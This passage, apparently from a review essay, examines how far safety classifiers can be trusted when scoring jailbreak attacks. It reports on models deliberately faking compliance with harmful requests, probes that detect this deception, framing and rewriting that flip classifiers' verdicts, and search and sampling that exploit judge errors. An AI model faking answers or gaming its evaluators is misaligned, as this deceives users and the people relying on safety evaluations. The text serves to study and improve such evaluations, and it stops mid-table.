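Panfilov and colleagues studied models that produce such answers on purpose. A developer typically wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but it can't be all three when a request is harmful. It can refuse, which is unhelpful; comply, which is harmful; or pretend to comply while giving an answer that won't work, which is dishonest. Panfilov and colleagues call this last option strategic dishonesty.

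Over 80 models received harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset, with instructions to choose one of the three values to sacrifice. The instructions included an argument for each choice and an example. Each model had to reason about the options, name its choice and then write the response.

Many models often faked an answer. Among Google's Gemini models, the share of faked answers rose with size and with each generation. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 faked often, but Grok 3 usually did not. GLM 4.5 Air faked more than the larger GLM 4.5, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Among the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, the share was 19.4% for the 32B version and no more than 2.2% for the three smaller ones.

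Panfilov and colleagues could not explain these differences. Faking had no reliable correlation with general capability (r = 0.21 across 41 models). It also did not differ significantly between two stages of training or between models with and without reasoning, and it was unrelated to a separate measure of lying. But the reasoning comparison used only four Qwen3 models, each in two modes, and the lying comparison used only nine models, so both could easily have missed a real effect.

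The experiment measures what a model chooses when told that faking is an option, but it doesn't show how often models fake under an ordinary attack. The evidence for spontaneous faking is mostly anecdotal, such as a report that Claude 3 Opus sometimes pretended to accept a request while giving unhelpful information.

In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to give harmful-sounding answers with deliberate flaws. They used a judge to remove refusals, including responses that turned to general background, so this test doesn't cover polite redirection. They then ran eight harm classifiers on the remaining answers. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers from four of the models.

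| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench prompt | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.955 |
| WildGuard | 0.955 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.868 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.894 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.843 |
| JailJudge | 0.879 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.894 |
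| HarmScore | 0.805 | 0.865 | 0.887 | 0.986 |
| Llama Guard | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.425 |

If the answers really were harmless, the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate on them was nearly 100%, compared with 26.8% on the JailbreakBench set. Llama Guard did best overall, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its known tendency to flag too little. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, but GPT-5's average score was only 0.153.

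The assumption that the answers were harmless is the weak point, because a model told to insert errors may leave useful steps in place, and Panfilov and colleagues report no expert labels for the answers. Their evidence that the models were faking comes instead from the models' internal activity.

### What the internal probes recovered

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity instead of its text. Panfilov and colleagues trained their probes on examples in which a model presented the same facts honestly or dishonestly. For each new response, they averaged the probe's output over all tokens in the reasoning and the answer.

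The probes were tested on school maths problems with known answers, which Nikolić and colleagues had rewritten to sound harmful. Each model was told to fake its answers to the harmful-sounding problems that it could solve in a harmless version, so a wrong answer was very likely deliberate. The probe had to separate these wrong answers from the correct ones. The table gives its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR (100% is perfect), alongside the score for GPT-5 reading the model's written reasoning and answer.

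| Model | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The probes worked well on the larger models and poorly on the small ones. The probe scores are somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever internal layer performed best. GPT-5 did about as well without access to the internal activity, probably because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive. An ordinary harm classifier would not have this evidence, since it receives only the final response.

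Panfilov and colleagues also shifted QwQ-32B's internal activity along the direction that the probe had learned. Shifting it one way reduced the share of newly wrong maths answers to 5%, and shifting it the other way raised the share to 96%. This is good evidence that the probe had detected something that helps cause the faking.

The probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers that each of three 32B models gave to ClearHarm requests, and no more than 4.8% of answers to ordinary harmless questions. However, the two sets of answers differ in topic as well as honesty, so a probe that only detected harmful subjects would do equally well. A better control would use accurate harmful answers.

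Panfilov and colleagues came closer to that control when they attacked Qwen3-32B under two system prompts, one instructing it to be safe and the other to fake harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier scored the faking model's outputs as harmful almost immediately, which would make this defence look like a complete failure. But the probe labelled 96% of those outputs deceptive, while it labelled the successful attacks on the safety-prompted model honest. If the probe's labels were accurate, only about 4% of the classifier's flags on the faking model were correct.

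This is the closest of these experiments to a matched comparison because the underlying model, attack and classifier stay the same, but its labels come from a probe. QwQ-32B's probe still worked after the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers without any instruction to deceive, but Qwen3-32B's probe failed after the same fine-tuning. They connect this failure to written reasoning that did not reflect what the model was doing. The system-prompt experiment also used Qwen3-32B, so people who can check the answers need to confirm its 96% figure.

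### Classifier error or a different construct

Flagging a deliberate fake is correct if the classifier is supposed to measure absence of refusal, but it is an error if the classifier is supposed to measure usable content, whether or not the falsehood is intended. A classifier could in principle avoid this error by checking facts, although SEAV, the web-searching judge, still accepted many deliberately false answers.

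Panfilov and colleagues say that StrongREJECT was designed to separate compliance from accuracy, and they count its high scores for fake answers as a failure. But the judge is instructed to rate how specific and convincing an answer is, and a good fake is both. The judge is arguably following its instructions correctly, and a researcher who reported its score as a measure of real harm would be the one making the mistake. The HarmBench rules also count a clear attempt even when it fails, and a fake looks exactly like one.

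The willingness construct is harder to apply because the correct label depends partly on the model's intention. The usual argument for counting false answers, that a later model may know more, doesn't work for a model that fails on purpose, because greater knowledge would probably help it write more convincing fake answers.

Suppose two models give word-for-word the same instructions for a crumpled paper ball, one out of ignorance and one on purpose. The ignorant model was willing to help and the other was not, so the correct labels differ. A classifier that reads only the text must give both responses the same label, so no amount of training on text could make it right about both. To distinguish them, it would need the model's reasoning, its internal activity or some other evidence about the model.

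A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring usable content, but a defence based on faking would then be very hard to evaluate. Nearly all of its responses would be the kind that current classifiers mislabel, so an expert would have to check them.

### The missing matched pairs

Testing whether a defence changes a classifier's error rates requires running the same model with and without the defence, under the same attack and on the same requests. People would then label flagged and unflagged responses from both versions, without knowing which version wrote each one. None of these three studies did all of this. Hughes and colleagues reviewed only flagged responses, and their two Llama models may not have the same base. FAR.AI labelled flagged and unflagged responses, but from unrelated models. Panfilov and colleagues used one model in two conditions, but had no human labels.

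The main obstacle is probably getting enough harmful responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in TPR from 90% to 80% at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 harmful responses from each model. If 5% of the defended model's responses are harmful, people would have to read about 4,000 responses to find 200 harmful ones.

The human labels behind *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cover both defended and undefended models, so they may already contain a useful part of the answer in unpublished form. Publishing separate counts of correct flags, false positives, missed harms and correct rejections for each condition would let others calculate the TPR and FPR without new labelling.

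## How attacks and wording change the classifier's errors

Attacks, like defences, change the text that a classifier reads. An attacked model might describe the eight folds of a paper crane plainly, present them as a bedtime story, or bury two of them in a page of garbled text. A classifier made by prompting a language model may also label the same response differently when a researcher rewords the prompt or switches the model. One 2026 study concludes that classifiers do little better than chance on responses to attacks.

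### An audit with 6,642 human labels

That study is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, cited earlier for its precision-corrected success rates. It tested 100 randomly drawn HarmBench behaviours on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. Direct prompting sends the plain request many times. GCG adds a string of characters found by automated search, and GCG-REINFORCE guides a similar search with a classifier's scores.

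People then rated responses from 1 to 5:

1. explicit refusal
2. indirect refusal, such as changing the subject
3. partial compliance with heavy caveats
4. compliance with reservations
5. full compliance

A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model complied, not whether its facts were right, so the criterion comes close to measuring the willingness construct. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and got the other 4,272 labels from a commercial service. They reviewed 90 of the service's assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful/harmless labels.

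Of the 6,642 responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its observation that ratings become rarer from level 1 to level 5 fits the counts.

The researchers tested four fine-tuned classifiers (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a reduced set of 2,746 responses. The set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

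Accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. Under direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. But each pairing of attack and model has only about 137 responses on average, so this 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. The two figures were also chosen in the paper as extremes.

Moving the cutoff did not help much. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

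### Why flagged responses are a hard test

People labelled only responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier had flagged, so the audit makes other classifiers look worse if they tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 90 of the harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, and people label only those 180. The table compares three other classifiers that each have the same TPR (90%) and FPR (10%) as the filter over all 1,000 responses. They differ only in how often they make the same mistakes as the filter.

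| Classifier's errors | Correct on 90 harmful | Correct on 90 harmless | Accuracy on the 180 flagged | Balanced accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the filter's | 90 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Partly shared | 85 | 36 | 67% | 90% |
| Independent of the filter's | 81 | 81 | 90% | 90% |

A copy of the filter scores 50% on the flagged responses because it accepts all of them. This makes it look no better than chance, although it does much better on the full set. AUROC has the same problem because it is computed on the same subset.

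A classifier also gets no credit for catching any of the 10 harmful responses that the filter missed, because nobody labels them.

The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than its title. It shows that these four classifiers can barely tell whether a StrongREJECT flag is correct, not that they guess at random over everything an attack produces. This is still a serious problem, because researchers who score attacks with StrongREJECT would count every flagged response as a success, and 78% of those in the sample were harmless. Checking the flags with a second classifier would tell them very little.

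Mu's comparison suggests that leaving out refusals does not by itself make the task this hard. JailMeter-Eva contains no refusals, but its responses weren't selected because a classifier had flagged them. Even the JailbreakBench prompt, one of the weaker judges in that comparison, caught 55 of the 73 successful jailbreaks and had a balanced accuracy of about 82%. The classifiers, models and attacks differed, so the gap between 82% and 57% doesn't measure the selection effect, though it is consistent with a large one.

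The human rubric may also have lowered the scores. It has no level for off-topic or garbled answers, and people may have put them at level 1, the most common rating. It also counts partial compliance as harmful, whereas the HarmBench rules exclude vague responses. Some of the HarmBench classifier's apparent errors could therefore arise because the rubric and the HarmBench rules define harm differently.

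### When several classifiers agree

If the four classifiers made unrelated mistakes, their agreement would be good evidence that a label was correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement with a concordance score. Let p be the share of classifiers that flag a response. Then

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A term with a share of zero counts as zero. With four classifiers, the score is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when three agree and 0 when they split evenly.

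The researchers averaged this agreement score over the responses to each behaviour and compared it with the classifiers' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably go with high accuracy. On several behaviours, the classifiers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The classifiers' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings either.

To test whether four classifiers fail on the same responses, the researchers set each one aside in turn and sorted the responses by how many of the other three were right. One classifier was correct on only 17% of the responses that the other three all got wrong. When exactly one of the other three was right, the set-aside classifiers were correct 34% to 45% of the time.

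The researchers take this as evidence that some responses are hard for every classifier, but a shared tendency to flag too much could produce a similar drop in accuracy. Suppose four classifiers each flag 80% of harmful responses and 70% of harmless ones, with independent errors within each group. Each is right 55% of the time on a set with equal numbers of each. If three of them are wrong about a response, there is a 98% chance that it is harmless, because they rarely all miss a harmful one. The fourth would wrongly flag 70% of harmless responses, so its accuracy on these cases would be only 31%. Comparing accuracy separately for harmful and harmless responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

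### A benchmark of easily judged behaviours

As a remedy, the researchers propose ReliableBench, which keeps only the 41 behaviours on which the four classifiers were most accurate. The classifiers' average accuracy on these behaviours is 70%.

Part of this improvement is probably luck. The researchers ranked the behaviours and measured the improvement with the same labels. Even if all 100 behaviours were equally hard, some would score higher by chance, and choosing the top 41 would raise accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points, assuming 27 responses per behaviour (the average in the balanced set). New responses to the same 41 behaviours would give a fairer estimate.

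Keeping only easily judged behaviours makes the judgements more consistent, but it also narrows the construct being measured. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, the filter would tend to remove propaganda, and a defence that stopped only violent requests would look better on ReliableBench than on the full set.

ReliableBench can still be useful for comparing attacks on the behaviours it contains. A researcher making claims about harm in general also needs the other 59 behaviours, probably with human labels.

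The researchers also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four classifiers judged correctly, to help find weaknesses in new classifiers. Because they chose the responses for their difficulty, accuracy on this set is a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary evaluation.

### Harmless framing around the same content

The studies so far do not show whether a classifier's errors changed because the responses differed in harm or in wording. Gao held the harm fixed by adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text. This is similar to the experiment suggested earlier of adding or removing warnings around the same eight folds.

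The four classifiers came from Gao's precision comparison: the HarmBench classifier, which caught nearly all the harmful responses, and three small prompted judges, which missed many. Gao took the harmful responses that each classifier had correctly flagged and added four kinds of framing. The flip rate is the share of these responses that the classifier no longer flagged.

| Classifier | Responses tested | Flipped by any framing | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by irrelevant pleasantries |
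|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 57.1% | 38.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 100% | 87.5% | 68.8% |

The last column is a control because the pleasantries have nothing to do with safety. They still flipped many labels, which suggests the prompted judges are sensitive to almost any added text. But the refusal sentence flipped even more, so these judges also seem to treat an apology as evidence that the model refused.

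If a defence only made a model apologise before complying, Phi-3.5-mini would stop flagging about 39% of the harmful responses it had caught before, and a reader could wrongly credit the defence with preventing harm.

Gao had two people independently label 80 of the flipped responses, and they agreed that 75 still contained the harmful content. A review of the other five found that they did too. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators, so people can make this mistake too.

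A deliberate attack on the HarmBench classifier, using an automated search with access to its weights, flipped its verdict on 21 of 30 responses that it had confidently and correctly flagged.

Gao compared the two kinds of classifier on only one dataset, the HarmBench classifier's own validation set, so the test probably favours that classifier. The prompted judges had untuned instructions and at most about 7 billion parameters. Two of the flip rates come from only 47 and 16 responses. For Qwen2.5-3B, a 95% interval for the flip rate runs from about 79% to 100%.

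The flip rates also cover only responses that each classifier had correctly flagged, so the set differed between classifiers. They measure how often framing makes a classifier miss harm, not whether it also makes the classifier flag harmless responses.

### Retelling a response in another style

The HarmBench classifier did worse when the style of the whole response changed. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses from the JailbreakBench validation set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. They ran four fine-tuned classifiers on the original and rewritten versions.

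| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | FPR, original | FPR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the classifiers missed more harm in the stories and also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses. In item response theory, this looks like a higher threshold. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24%, while bullet points changed no classifier's miss rate by more than 2 percentage points.

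Each of the 50 harmful responses accounts for 2 percentage points of the miss rate, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase means it missed 12 more responses. Llama Guard 3's changes come from one harmful and three harmless responses. *Know Thy Judge* reports a 12-point increase for WildGuard in its text, but its table shows 10.

Human labellers without access to the originals relabelled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the original ones 99% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the rewriting did not make harmful responses harmless, but yes/no labels could hide a change in severity. A story about folding a crane may contain all eight folds and still be harder to follow than a list. If the stories were less specific, some of the extra misses could reflect milder harm rather than a failure of invariance.

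Gao's results for fiction are very different from those of Eiras and colleagues. Gao presented unchanged harmful text as fiction, which flipped only 1.5% of the HarmBench classifier's correct flags. Eiras and colleagues rewrote every sentence, which may have removed the direct wording that the classifier relies on. A classifier can therefore pass a test that only adds framing and still fail when an attack makes the model write in another style.

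### Changing the judge's instructions or model

The wording of a prompted judge's instructions can also change its results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the same grading instructions and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge scored responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 behaviours, with one response per model for each behaviour.

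DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording of the judge's prompt. Prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role for the judge still produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. Broad differences, such as whether the judge had to assess each claim separately, did not account for most of the variation.

The wording also affected the models unequally. GPT-4.1's rate varied by 2.1 points, compared with 24.2 for DeepSeek V3. Under one version, GLM-5's rate was 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 5.8%, but under another they were 15.0% and 16.8%, which reversed their order. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every version.

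Copyright requests caused most of this sensitivity. Averaged over the six models, the harmful-response rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of 12 points. The rate for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the behaviours, varied by 39.6 points, enough to account for about 10 of those 12. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The versions probably changed whether the judge counted, say, a paraphrase of a protected text as harm. Without human labels, Zhang's experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

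Gao's untuned prompts could therefore explain some of the prompted judges' low TPRs. But the fact that wording had a large effect on copyright requests is weak evidence that better instructions would have raised a 3-billion-parameter judge's TPR from 5.9% to an acceptable level.

The choice of judge model can matter even more. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave the same grading prompt to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The measured success rate of I-GCG, a variant of the GCG attack, ranged from 6% to 88% across the three judges.

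Davis and colleagues reduced this range to 12 points by dividing the judgement into smaller tasks. A model reads only the response and writes down the request that it would answer. The model then compares this reconstruction with each of several similar but different requests and decides which of the two, if either, matches the original. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of these comparisons. Of the methods they tested against human labels, this one had the lowest average error, but it tends to miss successful attacks when the response reveals too little about the request. The three models could therefore agree closely partly because they miss the same harm.

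*The Missing Compliance Class* shows that the effect of the judge's model depends on the attack. Eight prompted judges sorted 900 responses from Qwen2.5 7B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, found 26 compliant responses to attacks that framed the request as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of these compliant, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled only 2 compliant despite its larger size. gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 compliant. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference on 8 of the 10 compliant responses to a more direct attack, which gives the target model examples to imitate, but on only 53 of 152 across all the attacks. A researcher using one of the smaller judges could therefore conclude that fiction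 is a weak attack when the judge has mislabelled its successes.

The grading instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they list fiction and disclaimers among the signs of evasion. The instructions count these signs only when a response lacks harmful detail, but the smaller judges seem to have given the style more weight than that condition. The reference probably also undercounted compliance. Human labels on a sample of the responses implied a compliance rate of 27.1%, compared with 16.5% from Gemini's labels on the same sample.

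The problem did not show in the overall agreement rate. On another 900 responses, these from Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none compliant but still agreed with the reference 78.0% of the time, because most of the responses were refusals, which it usually recognised.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted judges

Gao recommends fine-tuned classifiers over prompted judges. The evidence supports choosing the HarmBench classifier over a very small judge with untuned instructions, but it doesn't support preferring fine-tuned classifiers in general.

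Fine-tuned classifiers differ greatly in how much added text affects them. In another test by Eiras and colleagues, adding harmless text before and after each response left the HarmBench classifier's miss rate unchanged at 12%. Llama Guard 3's rose from 4% to 28%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 90%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 100%. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four on the original responses. When the added text was long enough, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose to 94%.

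Eiras and colleagues ran a similar test on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text in general, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 42%. It did worse than two of the fine-tuned harm classifiers and better than the other two. However, it was far more vulnerable than all four to text containing instructions on how to label the response, which supports their view that general judges can have additional weaknesses.

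Prompted judges can also be more accurate than fine-tuned classifiers. In Mu's comparison, JADES and the StrongREJECT judge both beat the HarmBench classifier. They ran on a much larger model than Gao's judges did. Mu did not add framing or rewrite the responses, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompted judges are also more robust to those changes.

None of these studies tests large prompted judges and fine-tuned classifiers on the same human-labelled responses before and after a change in style. Until a study does, a classifier's own test results are a better guide to its errors than its type. A prompted judge's results apply only to the combination of model and instructions tested, so changing either requires a new test.

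## What happens when the classifier becomes the target

A classifier's errors do more damage when people use its score to decide what happens next. An attacker can collect many responses and keep the one with the highest score. A search program can repeatedly edit a prompt, keeping the edits that raise the score. A developer can use the score as a reward for training a model. All three methods favour responses with the desired score, whether the score reflects real harm or a mistake by the classifier. A rise in the score that comes from such mistakes is called judge hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

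### Keeping the best of many responses

Suppose a model never gives usable instructions for folding a paper crane, but the classifier wrongly flags a share f of its responses. The earlier calculation for 50 harmless responses works for any number N. If the errors are independent and one flag counts as a success, the expected attack success rate is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 1.4%, a completely harmless model gives these results:

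| Responses per request | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 500 | 99.9% |

A better classifier only delays the problem. With f = 0.14%, the measured rate reaches about 75% after 1,000 responses instead of 100.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same f. If f were 2.8% for half of the requests and zero for the rest, the average would still be 1.4%, but the success rate at N = 100 would be 47% and could never rise above 50%. To predict the inflation, a researcher therefore needs to know both how common the false positives are and how they are spread over the requests.

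Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied how the success of Best-of-N attacks grows with the number of tries. The experiment made 100 randomly perturbed versions of each of 400 harmful requests and collected 300 responses to each version from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Two classifiers then scored all 12 million responses. Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of them, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Because both scored the same responses, the fifteenfold gap comes entirely from the classifiers.

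A second run used 10,000 perturbed versions of each request, with one response to each version. Granite flagged at least one response to each of the 400 requests, a success rate of 100%. The rate was 98.75% with the HarmBench classifier and 90.25% when counting only responses that both classifiers flagged.

Biroli labelled 500 responses from this run by hand and estimated that only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. False positives dominated on the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, where 2 of the 97 labelled responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests, so after 100 tries at each, it would count roughly three quarters of them as jailbroken even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

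The two harmful labels imply that about 0.03% of the responses to these requests were harmful and flagged only by Granite. At that rate, 100 tries would produce such a response for about 3% of the requests, and 10,000 tries for about 95%. So after 10,000 tries, most of the measured successes could be real even though nearly every flag is still wrong. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two labels.

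The probability that the first flagged response to a request is harmful equals the classifier's precision on that request, whether it took 10 independent tries or 10,000. But the requests that take thousands of tries are usually those where harmful responses are rarest and precision is lowest. The last few percentage points of a very high success rate come from these requests, so they are the least trustworthy.

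The classifiers also missed harmful responses in this run. Of 96 labelled responses that neither classifier had flagged, three were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million unflagged responses, about 119,000 would be harmful, compared with about 29,000 of the flagged ones. The 95% interval for the share runs from 1% to 9%. The 96 responses came from the full set of requests, so they don't show how much harm the classifiers missed on the hardest ones.

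### Repeated sampling without an attack

Repeated sampling also raises the true success rate, which makes real and false successes hard to tell apart. To examine this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment from the paper behind the 392-response attack described earlier. They sent 100 unaltered harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and collected 49 responses per request under each setting.

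With one response per request, the attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. When an attack counted as successful if any of 49 tries succeeded, the rate rose as the responses became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others.

Two sets of requests can have the same success rate with one try but very different rates with many. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the others never do. The success rate is 20% with either one try or 49 tries per request. If each try instead independently has a 20% chance of success for every request, the rate is 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49.

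Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect classifier in this part of their argument to isolate the effect of repeated sampling. The same arithmetic applies to false positives, so a setting that spreads the same number of them over more requests would raise the measured rate just as effectively. The experiment used a classifier to identify successful responses, so it can't show how much of the rise was real.

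They also compared two ways of picking the best of the 49 responses, and using the final classifier gave only a modestly higher success rate than using a separate scorer. This is weak evidence that the successes were real, because the original researchers had trained the scorer in the same way as the classifier, on different data from the same source. The scorer probably shared many of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier had wrongly flagged responses made up entirely of special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, until the original researchers filtered them out.

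### How much of a selected gain is real

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For a classifier that returns a number, it helps to write

score = harm + error

Suppose an attacker keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. If harm and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the average share of the gain in score that is real is

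Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

High scores are subject to regression to the mean because a response with an unusually high score probably has both more harm than average and an error that raises its score, each contributing in proportion to its variance. If harm and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is expected to score about 3.5 points above the mean, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 5.4. In both cases, half of the gain is actual harm on average. If error has three times the standard deviation of harm, only a tenth of the gain is actual harm, but more selection still produces more harm.

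When a classifier's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting the responses it scores as most harmful can produce no increase in actual harm. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose harm is still normal, but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Among 1,000 responses, the largest error is typically around 460, while the largest harm value is about 3. The response with the largest error nearly always gets the highest score, regardless of how harmful it is, so its expected harm is close to that of a response picked at random. Selecting from more responses increases the size of the error without increasing the expected harm.

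A yes/no label can't produce an enormous error. At worst, it limits the quality of the selected responses to the classifier's precision. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous when a program uses the classifier's underlying numerical score.

Ordinary validation provides little evidence about which case applies. If one response in 10,000 triggers a severe error, a validation set of 300 has a 3% chance of containing such a response, while an attack with 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of finding one.

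Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) gave the classic demonstration of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard, trained other models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising. The problem was less severe with larger imitations. Normally distributed errors that were independent of the gold score can't explain the fall, because part of each gain in the imitation's score would then also be a gain in the gold score. Strong optimisation must have reached responses on which the imitation's errors were more systematic.

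### Searching with the score as feedback

When an attacker keeps the best of many independent responses, f stays the same, but a search can raise f as it proceeds. Suppose one edit to the prompt makes the model give usable paper-crane instructions 5% of the time. Another makes it write a cheerful but empty guide 30% of the time, and the classifier flags half of these guides. A search guided by the classifier will select the second edit, because its responses are flagged 15% of the time rather than 5%, and base its next edits on it.

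*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit with 6,642 human labels, tested whether several attacks produced more harmful responses as their optimisation progressed. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat. The researchers conclude that current attacks may be optimising against noise in the classifiers.

The evidence for judge hacking during these runs is weaker than this suggests. Judge hacking requires the score to rise without a matching rise in harm, but neither harm nor the classifiers' scores rose consistently.

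The flat ratings are also limited evidence because people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT classifier had flagged. Suppose it flags 2% of an attack's early responses and 40% of its late ones, and 22% of the flagged responses are harmful at both stages. The share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful rises about twentyfold, from 0.44% to 8.8%, but the human ratings stay flat. The researchers acknowledge that the filter probably removed most refusals. They take the result as support for the idea that attacks stop models from refusing without making the answers more harmful. That is a reasonable reading, but attacks that work this way can still cause a lot of extra harm by reducing refusals.

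The audit also wrongly includes PAIR among the attacks that serve as a baseline without judge feedback. The researchers class GCG-REINFORCE as "explicit judge hacking" because it uses a classifier's scores in its search, and Best-of-N as "implicit" because it tries so many responses. They class direct prompting, GCG and PAIR as free of judge hacking, on the grounds that these attacks run without feedback from a judge. Yet they describe PAIR as rewriting prompts with feedback from the target model and a safety judge.

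The drop of Best-of-N from first place to last after the precision correction is better evidence about repeated sampling than about search, because Best-of-N makes independent attempts without learning from the scores. The researchers found that a single flag was very weak evidence that Best-of-N had broken a model. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps when the classifier's errors are independent, but on requests like Biroli's hardest ones, several flags could easily all be wrong.

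Some attackers now use the classifier's score to train their attacks as well as to search for them. A 2026 attack paper uses the HarmBench classifier both to reward its attack during training and to measure the final result, so the reported success rate includes any classifier errors the attack learned to exploit. OpenAI uses filters against reward hacking in GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system.

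### Training against a judge when the answers are known

Measuring judge hacking in harmful responses takes many human labels. Mathematics problems don't need these labels because their correct answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to satisfy judges that couldn't see the correct answers.

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. A judge read each problem and solution and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "yes", and training made solutions with an above-average reward more likely. The judges did not change during training. Wang tested 12 pairs of model and judge, with two to four runs of each.

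The table gives averages for six pairs. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on 200 test problems, before training and after 150 steps. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is measured on solutions sampled on the training problems, before training and over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Trained model | Accuracy | Accepted by the judge | False-positive rate |
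|---|---|---|---|---|
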